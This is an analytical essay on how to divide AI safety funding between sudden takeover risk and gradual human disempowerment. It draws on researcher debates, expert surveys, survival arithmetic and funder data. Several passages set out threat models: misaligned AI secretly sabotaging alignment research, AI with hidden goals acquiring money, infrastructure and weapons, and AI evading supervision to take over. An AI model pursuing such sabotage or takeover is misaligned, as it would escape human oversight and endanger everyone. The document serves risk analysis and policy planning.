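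Davidson agrees that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. His strongest argument is that leaders could still avoid losing control themselves. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If researchers solve alignment, truthful AI advisers can warn these people that they are about to lose control. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, Davidson thinks they could agree to stop competing before they all lost.

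Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, whose nominal heads often serve the institution more than they direct it. He expects AI in a government to serve the institution too, with the humans in charge rubber-stamping what it proposes. The alternative, government AI that is loyal to the president personally, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight it. Davidson asks why leaders who saw this coming wouldn't change the AI's goals. Krueger suggests that some would knowingly accept it. A leader might take a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI does as it pleases. Each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on rivals to do the same.

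Good advice also has to reach people who will act on it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. If half of the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half think that's stupid, the race continues. Davidson can reply that he needs only a few dozen people to agree, not thousands of officials. His argument is therefore most persuasive if power is already concentrated, which is one of the outcomes he fears.

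### What counts as aligned?

Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit proposes a modest standard, under which AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AI that meets this standard, and would require misalignment only if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagrees even under the modest standard. If AI met it, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does about AI that seeks power.

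Krueger describes a case that is hard to classify. Engineers know how to build aligned AI, but it performs worse than misaligned AI, so firms that use it lose to firms that don't, and misaligned AI spreads throughout the world. A funder can decide what to support without classifying the case. More alignment research would help if it closed the performance gap. Otherwise the money should go towards rules that make every firm use aligned AI despite the gap.

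Researchers call this sacrifice of performance the alignment tax. Krueger disagrees about its size with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if the tax is small. Krueger imagines two rival teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive, but that its humans will no longer be in power.

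Greenblatt replies that if alignment works, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let the humans decide what to do with that power in the long run. Keeping the humans alive costs little, since feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1% of the world's output today. B's chance of winning would then be almost 50%.

Greenblatt agrees that B is at a disadvantage if nobody has solved alignment, and he estimates its size. He assumes that B starts the race between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. B pauses for a month to work on alignment, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a two-in-six chance. The month's work succeeds half the time. B therefore wins and keeps its humans in charge in one case out of six, a third of its original chance. Greenblatt regards this as a failure of alignment, and he thinks B faces this disadvantage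 only once.

Krueger expects the tax to continue, partly because checking that a system is aligned will stay expensive even when the system is aligned. The losses from a continuing tax can compound. If the careful side lost a tenth of its relative strength in each round of competition, it would have about 35% of that strength left after ten rounds.

Davidson has another reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is independent of AI takeover. Its most distinctive version requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power, but badly enough to keep failing people for years. He suspects that this middle state is unstable. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems are fairly well aligned, they will make progress, and better-aligned successors will make more. If they secretly sabotage the research,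 the danger is an ordinary takeover. He allows that AI might instead have no motive to help but hide nothing, though he thinks humans would probably notice.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the opposing view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. People come to accept that AI pursues goals of its own, adopt ideologies that excuse this, and prefer AI that doesn't tell them unwelcome truths. Countries can't agree to stop because one country's AI could trust another's only after inspecting its training data and code, which no government will allow. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends. He finds the story coherent but thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely.

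Even if Davidson is right about misalignment, the best split changes little. In the running example, accumulative catastrophe has a 5% probability. Suppose 4 of those 5 percentage points require misaligned AI, and decisive-risk work is mostly alignment research. That research then addresses 24 points of risk instead of 20, while accumulative-risk work still addresses 5. With logarithmic returns, the split moves only from 80/20 to about 83/17. It would move further if the planner also concluded from Davidson's argument that an accumulative catastrophe was less likely.

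The scenarios that end in power concentration also remain a problem after they are renamed. Davidson notes that they differ from a coup because the elite need only let markets and culture take their course while everyone else loses influence. Safeguards against coups may do little to prevent this, so some work on accumulative risk would still be necessary.

### How a weakened society could make takeover easier

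In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition, such as war between great powers, that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks such a war could contribute at least as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined, even if the war did not itself destroy humanity's future. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it, which gives a percentage that can be compared directly with the risk from asteroids or engineered diseases.

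Ord lists gradual loss of control as a danger in its own right. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he says he has focused on an AI system seizing control, but also warns of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future". Such a slide could be a catastrophe if completed, and could raise the risk of a takeover even if it stopped partway.

Gradual disempowerment could make an AI takeover more likely and leave people less protected if one succeeded. An AI system with hidden goals would need money, infrastructure and weapons to take over, and a society that automates its economy and its army gives it access to all of them. People would have less protection because a misaligned system that still needed human engineers and miners would have a reason to keep them alive. A commenter under Davidson's post points out that even fairly serious misalignment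 might not be catastrophic while people remained economically indispensable.

Kasirzadeh describes another mechanism, in which each disruption uses up some of society's capacity to correct itself, so the next one is more likely to make matters worse. She applies this to cyberattacks and market crashes rather than takeover attempts, but her reasoning extends to those too. A government that could normally detect and stop a rogue system might fail if its officials couldn't tell real evidence from fake, or if the public no longer believed its warnings.

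Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who formerly led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, said in the Wiblin interview that the two risks will most likely combine. He expects humanity to be gradually disempowered to some extent before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. One of his co-authors says they are interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it increases takeover risk, much as races between AI developers do. Neither estimates how large this effect is. If they are right, such a catastrophe would be hard to classify by what would have prevented it, because either stopping the rogue system or keeping society strong might have been enough.

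Even a modest effect of erosion on takeover risk would change the budget. Suppose AI seriously erodes human influence in half of possible futures, and takeover has a 25% probability in those futures and 15% in the rest. The overall probability of takeover is then 20%, as in the running example. Work that lowers the chance of serious erosion from 50% to 25% reduces takeover risk to 17.5%. If it also halves accumulative risk, from 5% to 2.5%, it removes 5 percentage points of risk in total, twice the 2.5 the planner had counted. Accumulative-risk work should therefore get twice its previous weight, which moves the split from 80/20 to 67/33.

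These inputs are invented, like the ones used to test Davidson's argument, but they change how the money is divided far more, because takeover is the larger risk in the example. Cutting a 20% risk by an eighth removes as much risk as halving a 5% risk.

Erosion could also reduce the risk of takeover, if it frightened people into stopping AI development. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios underrate resistance, and describes how such a reaction could begin. People act on what they believe a technology is doing, whatever its measurable effects, and those who feel threatened may organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Psychologists also find that people want to win back a freedom when they think someone is taking it away.

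Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before anyone builds such a system, and might prevent anyone from building it.

But a backlash could also make matters worse. Jedlička expects that workers and firms who depend on AI will form a bloc to defend it, and that their conflict with its opponents could become violent. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Countries in domestic conflict may also be worse at supervising dangerous AI. Jedlička adds that takeover attempts may happen regardless of what the public thinks or does.

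He also expects countries to follow different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union's labour protections and welfare states might absorb job losses better than American institutions would. Erosion would matter most for takeover risk in the countries that build and run the most capable systems, even if other countries stayed healthy. Work on accumulative risk should therefore concentrate on those countries if the aim is to prevent takeover, but there is reason to spread it more widely if the aim is to preserve human influence for its own sake.

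### The arithmetic of surviving both

Even if neither danger made the other more likely, the value of preventing one would still depend on the other. Let d be the probability of a decisive catastrophe, and let a be the probability of an accumulative catastrophe in a future that escapes the decisive one. Humanity's future survives only if it avoids both:

probability of survival = (1 − d) × (1 − a)

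Lowering d by one percentage point raises the probability of survival by (1 − a) points, because the reduction helps only in futures that also escape the accumulative catastrophe. The gain is 0.95 points if a is 5%, but only 0.2 points if a is 80%. Preventing either catastrophe is therefore worth more when the other is unlikely.

Take a pessimist who puts decisive risk at 50% and accumulative risk at 80%:

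| Change | Calculation | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 × 0.20 | 10% |
| Halve decisive risk | 0.75 × 0.20 | 15% |
| Halve accumulative risk | 0.50 × 0.60 | 30% |
| Halve both | 0.75 × 0.60 | 45% |

Halving accumulative risk gains 20 points and halving decisive risk gains only 5. One is worth four times the other, although the probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.6. The general rule follows from the formula. Cutting d by a proportion r adds r × d × (1 − a) to the probability of survival, and cutting a by the same proportion adds r × a × (1 − d). The ratio of the two gains is

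d(1 − a) ÷ a(1 − d) = [d ÷ (1 − d)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

The odds of a catastrophe are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If both risks are cut by the same proportion, the ratio of their odds gives the relative value of the two cuts. A 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% risk has odds of 4 to 1, so cutting the 80% risk is worth four times as much.

The planner's weights should therefore use odds instead of probabilities. For risks of 20% and 5% this makes little difference. The ratio rises from 4 to 4.75, and the best split moves from 80/20 to about 83/17. It matters much more for the pessimist, whose recommended spending on decisive risk falls from 38% of the budget to 20%.

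The pessimist, who expects humanity to lose control gradually, should put less effort into preventing a takeover because he thinks four out of five futures saved from takeover will be lost later anyway. The rule assumes that a given effort can cut either risk by the same proportion. But a catastrophe that is almost certain may also be very hard to prevent, which would offset some of the extra weight given to gradual loss of control.

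Progress against one risk also makes work on the other more valuable. Once accumulative risk has fallen to 40%, halving decisive risk gains the pessimist 15 points instead of 5, so halving both gains 35 points, 10 more than the sum of the separate gains. The effect is tiny for a small donor. Cutting each risk by 1% of its current level gains 0.504 points, compared with 0.5 for the sum of the separate gains. Only someone who can change the risks substantially, such as a government or a very large foundation, needs to plan for the extra gain.

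The formula also shows why the planner can't ignore correlation after all. What matters is how often an accumulative catastrophe would happen in the futures that escape takeover, and this depends on whether the two dangers threaten the same futures. Here each catastrophe threatens half of all possible futures:

| Overlap between the threatened futures | Survival now | One danger removed | Both dangers removed |
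|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| As much as chance would produce | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Removing one danger saves the futures it threatened, except those the other danger would destroy anyway. This means it saves all of them if the two dangers don't overlap and none if they overlap completely. For AI, the overlap is probably greater than chance would produce, but not complete, because a world in which firms and states race to deploy AI with little oversight is more exposed to both dangers than a world that proceeds carefully.

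In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) describe a related problem for a society that faces several disasters at once, such as nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, mega-viruses and climate change. They show that society shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

Two policies that each avert a catastrophe can be worthwhile separately but not together. In a simplified example, hardship equals 1 divided by income, and today's income is 1. A policy that permanently takes 30% of income leaves 0.7, so hardship rises from 1 to 1.43. A second such policy takes 30% of what remains, which leaves 0.49 and raises hardship to 2.04. The second policy adds 0.61 units of hardship, compared with 0.43 for the first, because people who are already poorer suffer more from another cut. If averting each catastrophe prevents 0.5 units, either policy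 alone reduces hardship overall, but both together add 1.04 units and prevent only 1.

The effect disappears when the policies are cheap. City A.M.'s *Avoiding armageddon*, a newspaper summary of the research, explains that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning still works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. The world's AI safety budget of $100 million a year is far too small to make anyone noticeably poorer. But a long halt to AI development or a ban on automating most jobs could cost a large share of future income, so a government should consider such measures together. The right combination may also depend on the government's values. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces a chart from the paper covering seven catastrophes, including floods, storms and earthquakes. In the chart, the set worth averting changes in a complicated way with how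 patient society is and how much it dislikes risk.

The two kinds of dependence can have opposite effects. In the income example, paying to avert one disaster weakens the case for paying to avert the next, whereas averting one existential catastrophe strengthens the case for averting the other because there is more left to lose. Both effects support Martin and Pindyck's conclusion that judging catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal.

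### When shared work is worth more

If the two risks depend on each other, more projects belong in the shared category because they reduce both. If Davidson is right, alignment research also reduces much of the accumulative risk. If Duvenaud is right, work that preserves human influence also reduces the risk of takeover. An estimate of a project's value therefore has to include effects that its funders didn't intend.

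Shared work is even more valuable when the two risks threaten the same futures. In the case of complete overlap, half of all futures face both dangers. A project that makes a tenth of those futures safe from both, perhaps by slowing an international race, raises the probability of survival from 50% to 55%. Suppose instead that one specialised project removes the danger of takeover from a tenth of the threatened futures, and another removes the accumulative danger from a tenth, chosen independently. Only 1% of the threatened futures become safe from both, so the probability of survival rises to just 50.5%. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but any overlap beyond chance also makes shared work more valuable.

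A specialised project can still be the better choice when the field's spending is very uneven. The grid-protection project described earlier beat a specialised one despite being only 60% as effective against each risk, but that result holds when marginal returns are equal for the two risks. In the example of a field split 95/5, marginal returns were 0.21 for decisive-risk work and 1 for accumulative-risk work. The shared project would then yield 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 1, or about 0.73, compared with 1 for specialised accumulative-risk work.

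Some projects reduce one risk and increase the other. Central control of advanced AI might prevent a takeover but also help a small group dominate everyone else. Rules that keep humans in charge of important decisions can also backfire. Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to AI that really is aligned could be a grave mistake, because such AI might handle dangers better than people can.

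If a project does 1 unit of decisive-risk work but undoes 0.3 units of accumulative-risk work, its net value in a balanced field is 0.7 units. In the field split 95/5, the decisive-risk work is worth only 0.21 units and the loss is still 0.3. The net value is then about −0.09 units, so a funder would do more good by leaving the money unspent.

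## How likely is each kind of catastrophe?

The running example uses invented probabilities of 20% and 5%, and real estimates to replace them are hard to find. Many people have published a probability of AI catastrophe, but they define catastrophe differently and set different deadlines, and very few give separate estimates for abrupt and gradual catastrophes.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

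The panel considered 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI-designed weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked them how likely each level of harm was over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, they went by the most severe level. They answered once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no further safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts against the risks.

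The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, inequality and unemployment came to 11%, the same as power centralization. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and even with mitigations none fell below 5%. The ranking is uncertain because the ranges overlap. Under business as usual, the range is 17–26% for dangerous capabilities and 12–25% for power centralization. The drop from business as usual to mitigations is a rough sign of how tractable each risk is, though a risk that starts higher also has more room to drop.

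"Catastrophic" here means something much milder than "existential". A harm qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something without a price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. COVID-19 would have qualified several times over, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already do more than that much damage each year. The top level has no upper limit, so it also includes extinction. The answers don't show how much of the 17% for misalignment represents extinction and how much represents a very expensive accident.

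Forecasting tournaments, where participants estimate and debate probabilities, suggest how much the threshold matters. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold such as 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues.

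Readers can't combine the 24 risks into a total either, and the panel never estimated one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they are probably correlated. Some also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

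### Why the survey can't give the ratio

A funder dividing a budget needs the ratio between decisive and accumulative risk, but can't get it by sorting the survey's categories, because they can include both kinds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines dangerous capabilities to include deception, weapons development and self-proliferation. The harm could come from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident, so it might be a takeover or further damage to a fragile society. Misalignment includes AI that seeks power, but also AI that fails people in less dramatic ways for years. Power centralization can also be sudden or gradual.

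Competitive dynamics, the race to build and deploy AI quickly, is more a cause of catastrophes than a catastrophe itself. The study's co-author Peter Slattery told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." Ord would call it a risk factor, and it probably raises both decisive and accumulative risk.

Gradual disempowerment has no category of its own. The closest category is loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers delegating key decisions to AI but also individuals feeling powerless or losing mental skills. Humans could also lose influence through inequality, governance failures or the loss of a shared picture of reality, which are all separate categories. An expert who was convinced that gradual disempowerment was coming would have had to spread that belief across at least four categories.

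The 2030 deadline also makes gradual risks look less likely. Suppose humans start to lose influence in 2026 and by 2045 can no longer recover it. That would be an existential catastrophe, yet an expert who foresaw all of it could have put the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 at zero. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster crossing the thresholds than a gradual social change. This bias favours decisive risk, so it would affect how a budget is split, unlike a bias that inflated every risk equally.

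In a separate survey question, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and their answers give a slightly different impression. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Loss of consensus reality, which is common in gradual scenarios, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Experts may have chosen risks outside their speciality for reasons the severity scale doesn't measure, or because those risks were in the news.

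Even a perfect set of categories would leave one number missing. The funder needs

existential probability = probability of catastrophic harm × chance that the harm proves existential

Suppose, for the sake of the example, that misalignment is a purely decisive risk and power centralization a purely accumulative one. Their probabilities under business as usual, 17% and 18%, suggest an even split. If one misalignment catastrophe in ten would prove existential, but only one power-centralization catastrophe in fifty, the existential risks are 1.7% and 0.36%, and the split is about 83/17. Swap the two fractions and it is about 16/84. The survey is compatible with either. (These splits weight the risks by probability. Using odds, as the arithmetic of surviving both risks recommends, would move the splits in this section by a few points at most.)

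### Estimates of existential catastrophe

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three outcomes that people often combine into a single probability of "doom": extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence. They give no probability for any of these outcomes, which can overlap, and they stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the remaining steps.

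Other people have given numbers. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made public in September 2026. David Duvenaud gave his in the 2025 interview with Wiblin. Paul Christiano gave his in *My views on doom* in 2023, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came out the same year. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate.

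| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | An irreversibly ruined future | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete | 46% |
| Critch | Extinction after humanity gradually cedes control to AI-run industry | Mostly 2030–2040 | 50% |
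| Duvenaud | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | 70–80% |

The first two rows exclude every future in which people survive without influence, so they probably omit more of the accumulative risk than of the decisive risk. They also give no cause for the extinction. Franzen, a journalist, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress or kill others, which neither figure includes unless it ends in extinction.

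When Wiblin asked Duvenaud how his figure divided between acute and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave only the total. He may have had no clean division to offer, since he expects the two to combine.

Duvenaud's total depends on his values as well as his forecasts. He counts a future as doom if competition replaces humanity with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. He said his probability would fall to 5–10% if he thought such a future was good, with the remaining danger being a single stable power that locked in mostly wrong values. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still give probabilities of doom that differ by a factor of about ten. In the planner's formula, this is a disagreement about stakes. It probably affects accumulative risk more than sudden risk, because gradual competition is the main way Duvenaud expects humans to be replaced.

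Christiano's estimates come closest to a breakdown by kind of catastrophe. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by AI that those systems create. He added 9 points for most humans dying from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for ruining the future in some other way during rapid technological change, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. If takeover counts as decisive risk and the last 15 points as accumulative risk, the split is about 59/41. The match is loose, since a takeover can follow a long erosion and a dystopia can begin with a coup. Christiano also told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

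*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked a more useful question than the Delphi study did. It asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligent system, a slow slide in which AI pursues measurable targets that stop serving people, war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own answers. They answered in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But a new survey with the same design would give funders something much closer to the ratio they need.

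In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He wrote those notes in a couple of days and labelled them "very rough".

Both of the likelier outcomes can also arrive gradually, so a planner who used this ratio to divide the budget 91/9 between decisive and accumulative risk would give accumulative risk too little. Suppose that misalignment catastrophe and extreme power concentration each have a 10% probability, which puts the scenario Davidson doubts at 1%. If misalignment catastrophe is always abrupt but power concentration is gradual half the time, decisive risk is 15% and accumulative risk is 6%, a split of about 71/29. Davidson is unconvinced by the gradual path through mildly misaligned AI but finds it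 possibly plausible, and any probability assigned to it would raise the accumulative share further.

### Does faster AI research change the ratio?

New evidence about the pace of AI research has made many people more worried about AI in general. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

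Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

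Acceleration leaves less time for work on either danger, so it plausibly raises both risks. If it raised each risk in the running example by half, to 30% and 7.5%, the ratio would still be 4:1 and the split would still be 80/20. The total risk matters when deciding how much to spend on AI safety overall, but it doesn't help the planner divide the money.

One reason to think that acceleration favours decisive risk is that a gradual catastrophe can happen only if a takeover doesn't happen first. If AI becomes able to overpower humanity in five years instead of twenty, institutions have fifteen fewer years in which to decay before then. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and AI may improve more slowly at tasks that aren't well specified, such as running a ministry or deceiving an army for months.

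### Capable but unreliable

Current AI systems are much more capable than they are reliable. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that, for now, this gap makes a takeover unlikely but slower harm more likely.

The size of the gap depends on how one counts success. Suppose a model completes a task 80% of the time. In four independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and all four times with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who wants to know what the model can do may care about the first number, while someone who depends on it every day cares about the second.

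Skorburg cites a test on real tax work in which the best models succeeded on 78% of single attempts but got a task right five times in a row only 29% of the time. Five independent attempts would give almost the same result (0.78⁵ ≈ 29%), so the errors look close to random, which makes them hard to avoid by keeping the models away from particular tasks. Skorburg also cites Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

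Companies respond by keeping AI under close supervision. In a study by Pan and colleagues that Skorburg also uses, 68% of the deployed AI agents measured took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and nearly half took fewer than five. About three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the results. Takeover scenarios, by contrast, require AI to run a criminal organisation undetected for months, or to behave well for years and then operate without human supply chains. Skorburg sees little sign that AI is reliable enough to do either.

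The gap will eventually close, and Skorburg worries most about how people will close it. Waymo's driverless taxis first became dependable in carefully chosen areas with new roads and good weather. Most other organisations will likewise have to rebuild human work around what AI can do, and some of the work they hand over to AI will be hard to take back. Skorburg therefore considers extinction very unlikely and a recoverable disaster, such as a major cyberattack, likely. Skorburg thinks the most plausible existential risk comes from handovers that people can't undo.

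The argument about takeover is persuasive for plans that a single mistake would expose. It is weaker if failures go unnoticed or nobody acts on them. An attempt with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so unreliability protects people only if they respond to the early failures. This protection could also disappear quickly as reliability improves. A plan with 100 steps that must all work succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

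Supervision is also looser in some places than Pan and colleagues' figures suggest. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A misaligned system could influence its successors most from inside an AI company, so close supervision in ordinary businesses is only partly reassuring.

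Unreliable AI could add to one kind of accumulative risk, but it slows another. In hospitals, banks and power companies, it could cause the frequent disruptions that wear down a society in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario. But unreliability slows gradual disempowerment, because firms that have to check AI's work still need people. Employment figures fit this so far. Nathan Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay Skorburg draws on, finds little or no evidence of mass job losses or a productivity boom. More recent data show some effect. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and that the bank sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service. These layoffs are still a small number compared with the roughly 160 million people who work in the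 United States.

Layoffs and delegation don't show that humans are permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Current data are mostly about the first step. A company that lets AI write its code can still replace the system or hire programmers again, at least while enough people know how to program.

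How much Skorburg's argument should change a budget depends on which parts of it still hold after these objections. If the reliability gap halves decisive risk to 10% and doubles accumulative risk to 10%, the best split between decisive and accumulative risk moves from 80/20 to 50/50. If it halves decisive risk and leaves accumulative risk at 5%, the split is 67/33. If it halves both, because firms that can't trust AI also keep their human staff, the split stays at 80/20. The 50/50 split requires organisations to make irreversible handovers to AI before it is reliable enough to take over, and the employment and supervision figures don't yet show that happening on a large scale.

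## How much effort does each risk already receive?

A planner who has chosen an 80/20 split still needs to know what others spend, because new money should go wherever the field falls short of that split. Funders report their grants by programme, not by the kind of catastrophe they hope to prevent, so estimating the current split takes some judgement.

### What funders spend on AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

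The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven funders. These are the five that expect to give most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
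| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Together they gave about $525 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.7 billion in 2026. The planner's $100 million was far too low, but the recommended percentages don't change because they depend only on ratios. Many of the entries are rough. The Longview forecast, for example, doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of the year, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

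Grant totals also overstate annual spending when the money is spread over several years. Coefficient Giving granted more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, over two years, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, over three. Together, the two grants add about $58 million a year to the field, less than half of their combined total.

Most of this money seems to go to decisive risk. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood, another grantee, works on AI control, which means safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned. Another $10 million will help start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Of the four AI grants that Coefficient Giving's announcement describes, only Epoch's has an obvious connection to gradual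 disempowerment, because Epoch is adding programmes on the economics of AI. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because its work on "AI resilience" includes AI's effects on young people as well as biosecurity and the safety of models.

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. That spending would be hard to measure even with full access to the companies' accounts, because a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both improving a product and doing alignment research. Including it would probably raise the decisive share, since Chin found that the companies' usual assessments concentrate on sudden dangers.

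### Britain's grants and the Humanity AI coalition

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful models before release, has run separate grant programmes for alignment and for the resilience of society. Its alignment fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The resilience programme was much smaller, at no more than £4 million in total. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

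If all the alignment grants count as decisive-risk work and all the resilience grants as accumulative-risk work, the institute split the money about 87/13 between the two. But many of the resilience projects deal with narrower problems, such as AI that can work out where a photograph was taken, or the security of telecom networks. Perhaps four are about people keeping their skills and their say in decisions as AI takes over tasks, with two on workers, one on local government and one on judges. If only those four count as accumulative-risk work, the split is about 97/3. The institute received over 300 applications, so a lack of applicants doesn't explain the shortage of funded projects.

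The institute doesn't expect to run a similar alignment programme in 2026, but it will have more money for its other work. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October. That was part of a package of around £600 million, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes as largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. The biggest share goes to biosecurity. An AI-designed pathogen would be a sudden danger, so most of the package probably addresses decisive risks too, although stronger public health systems would also help a society withstand smaller shocks.

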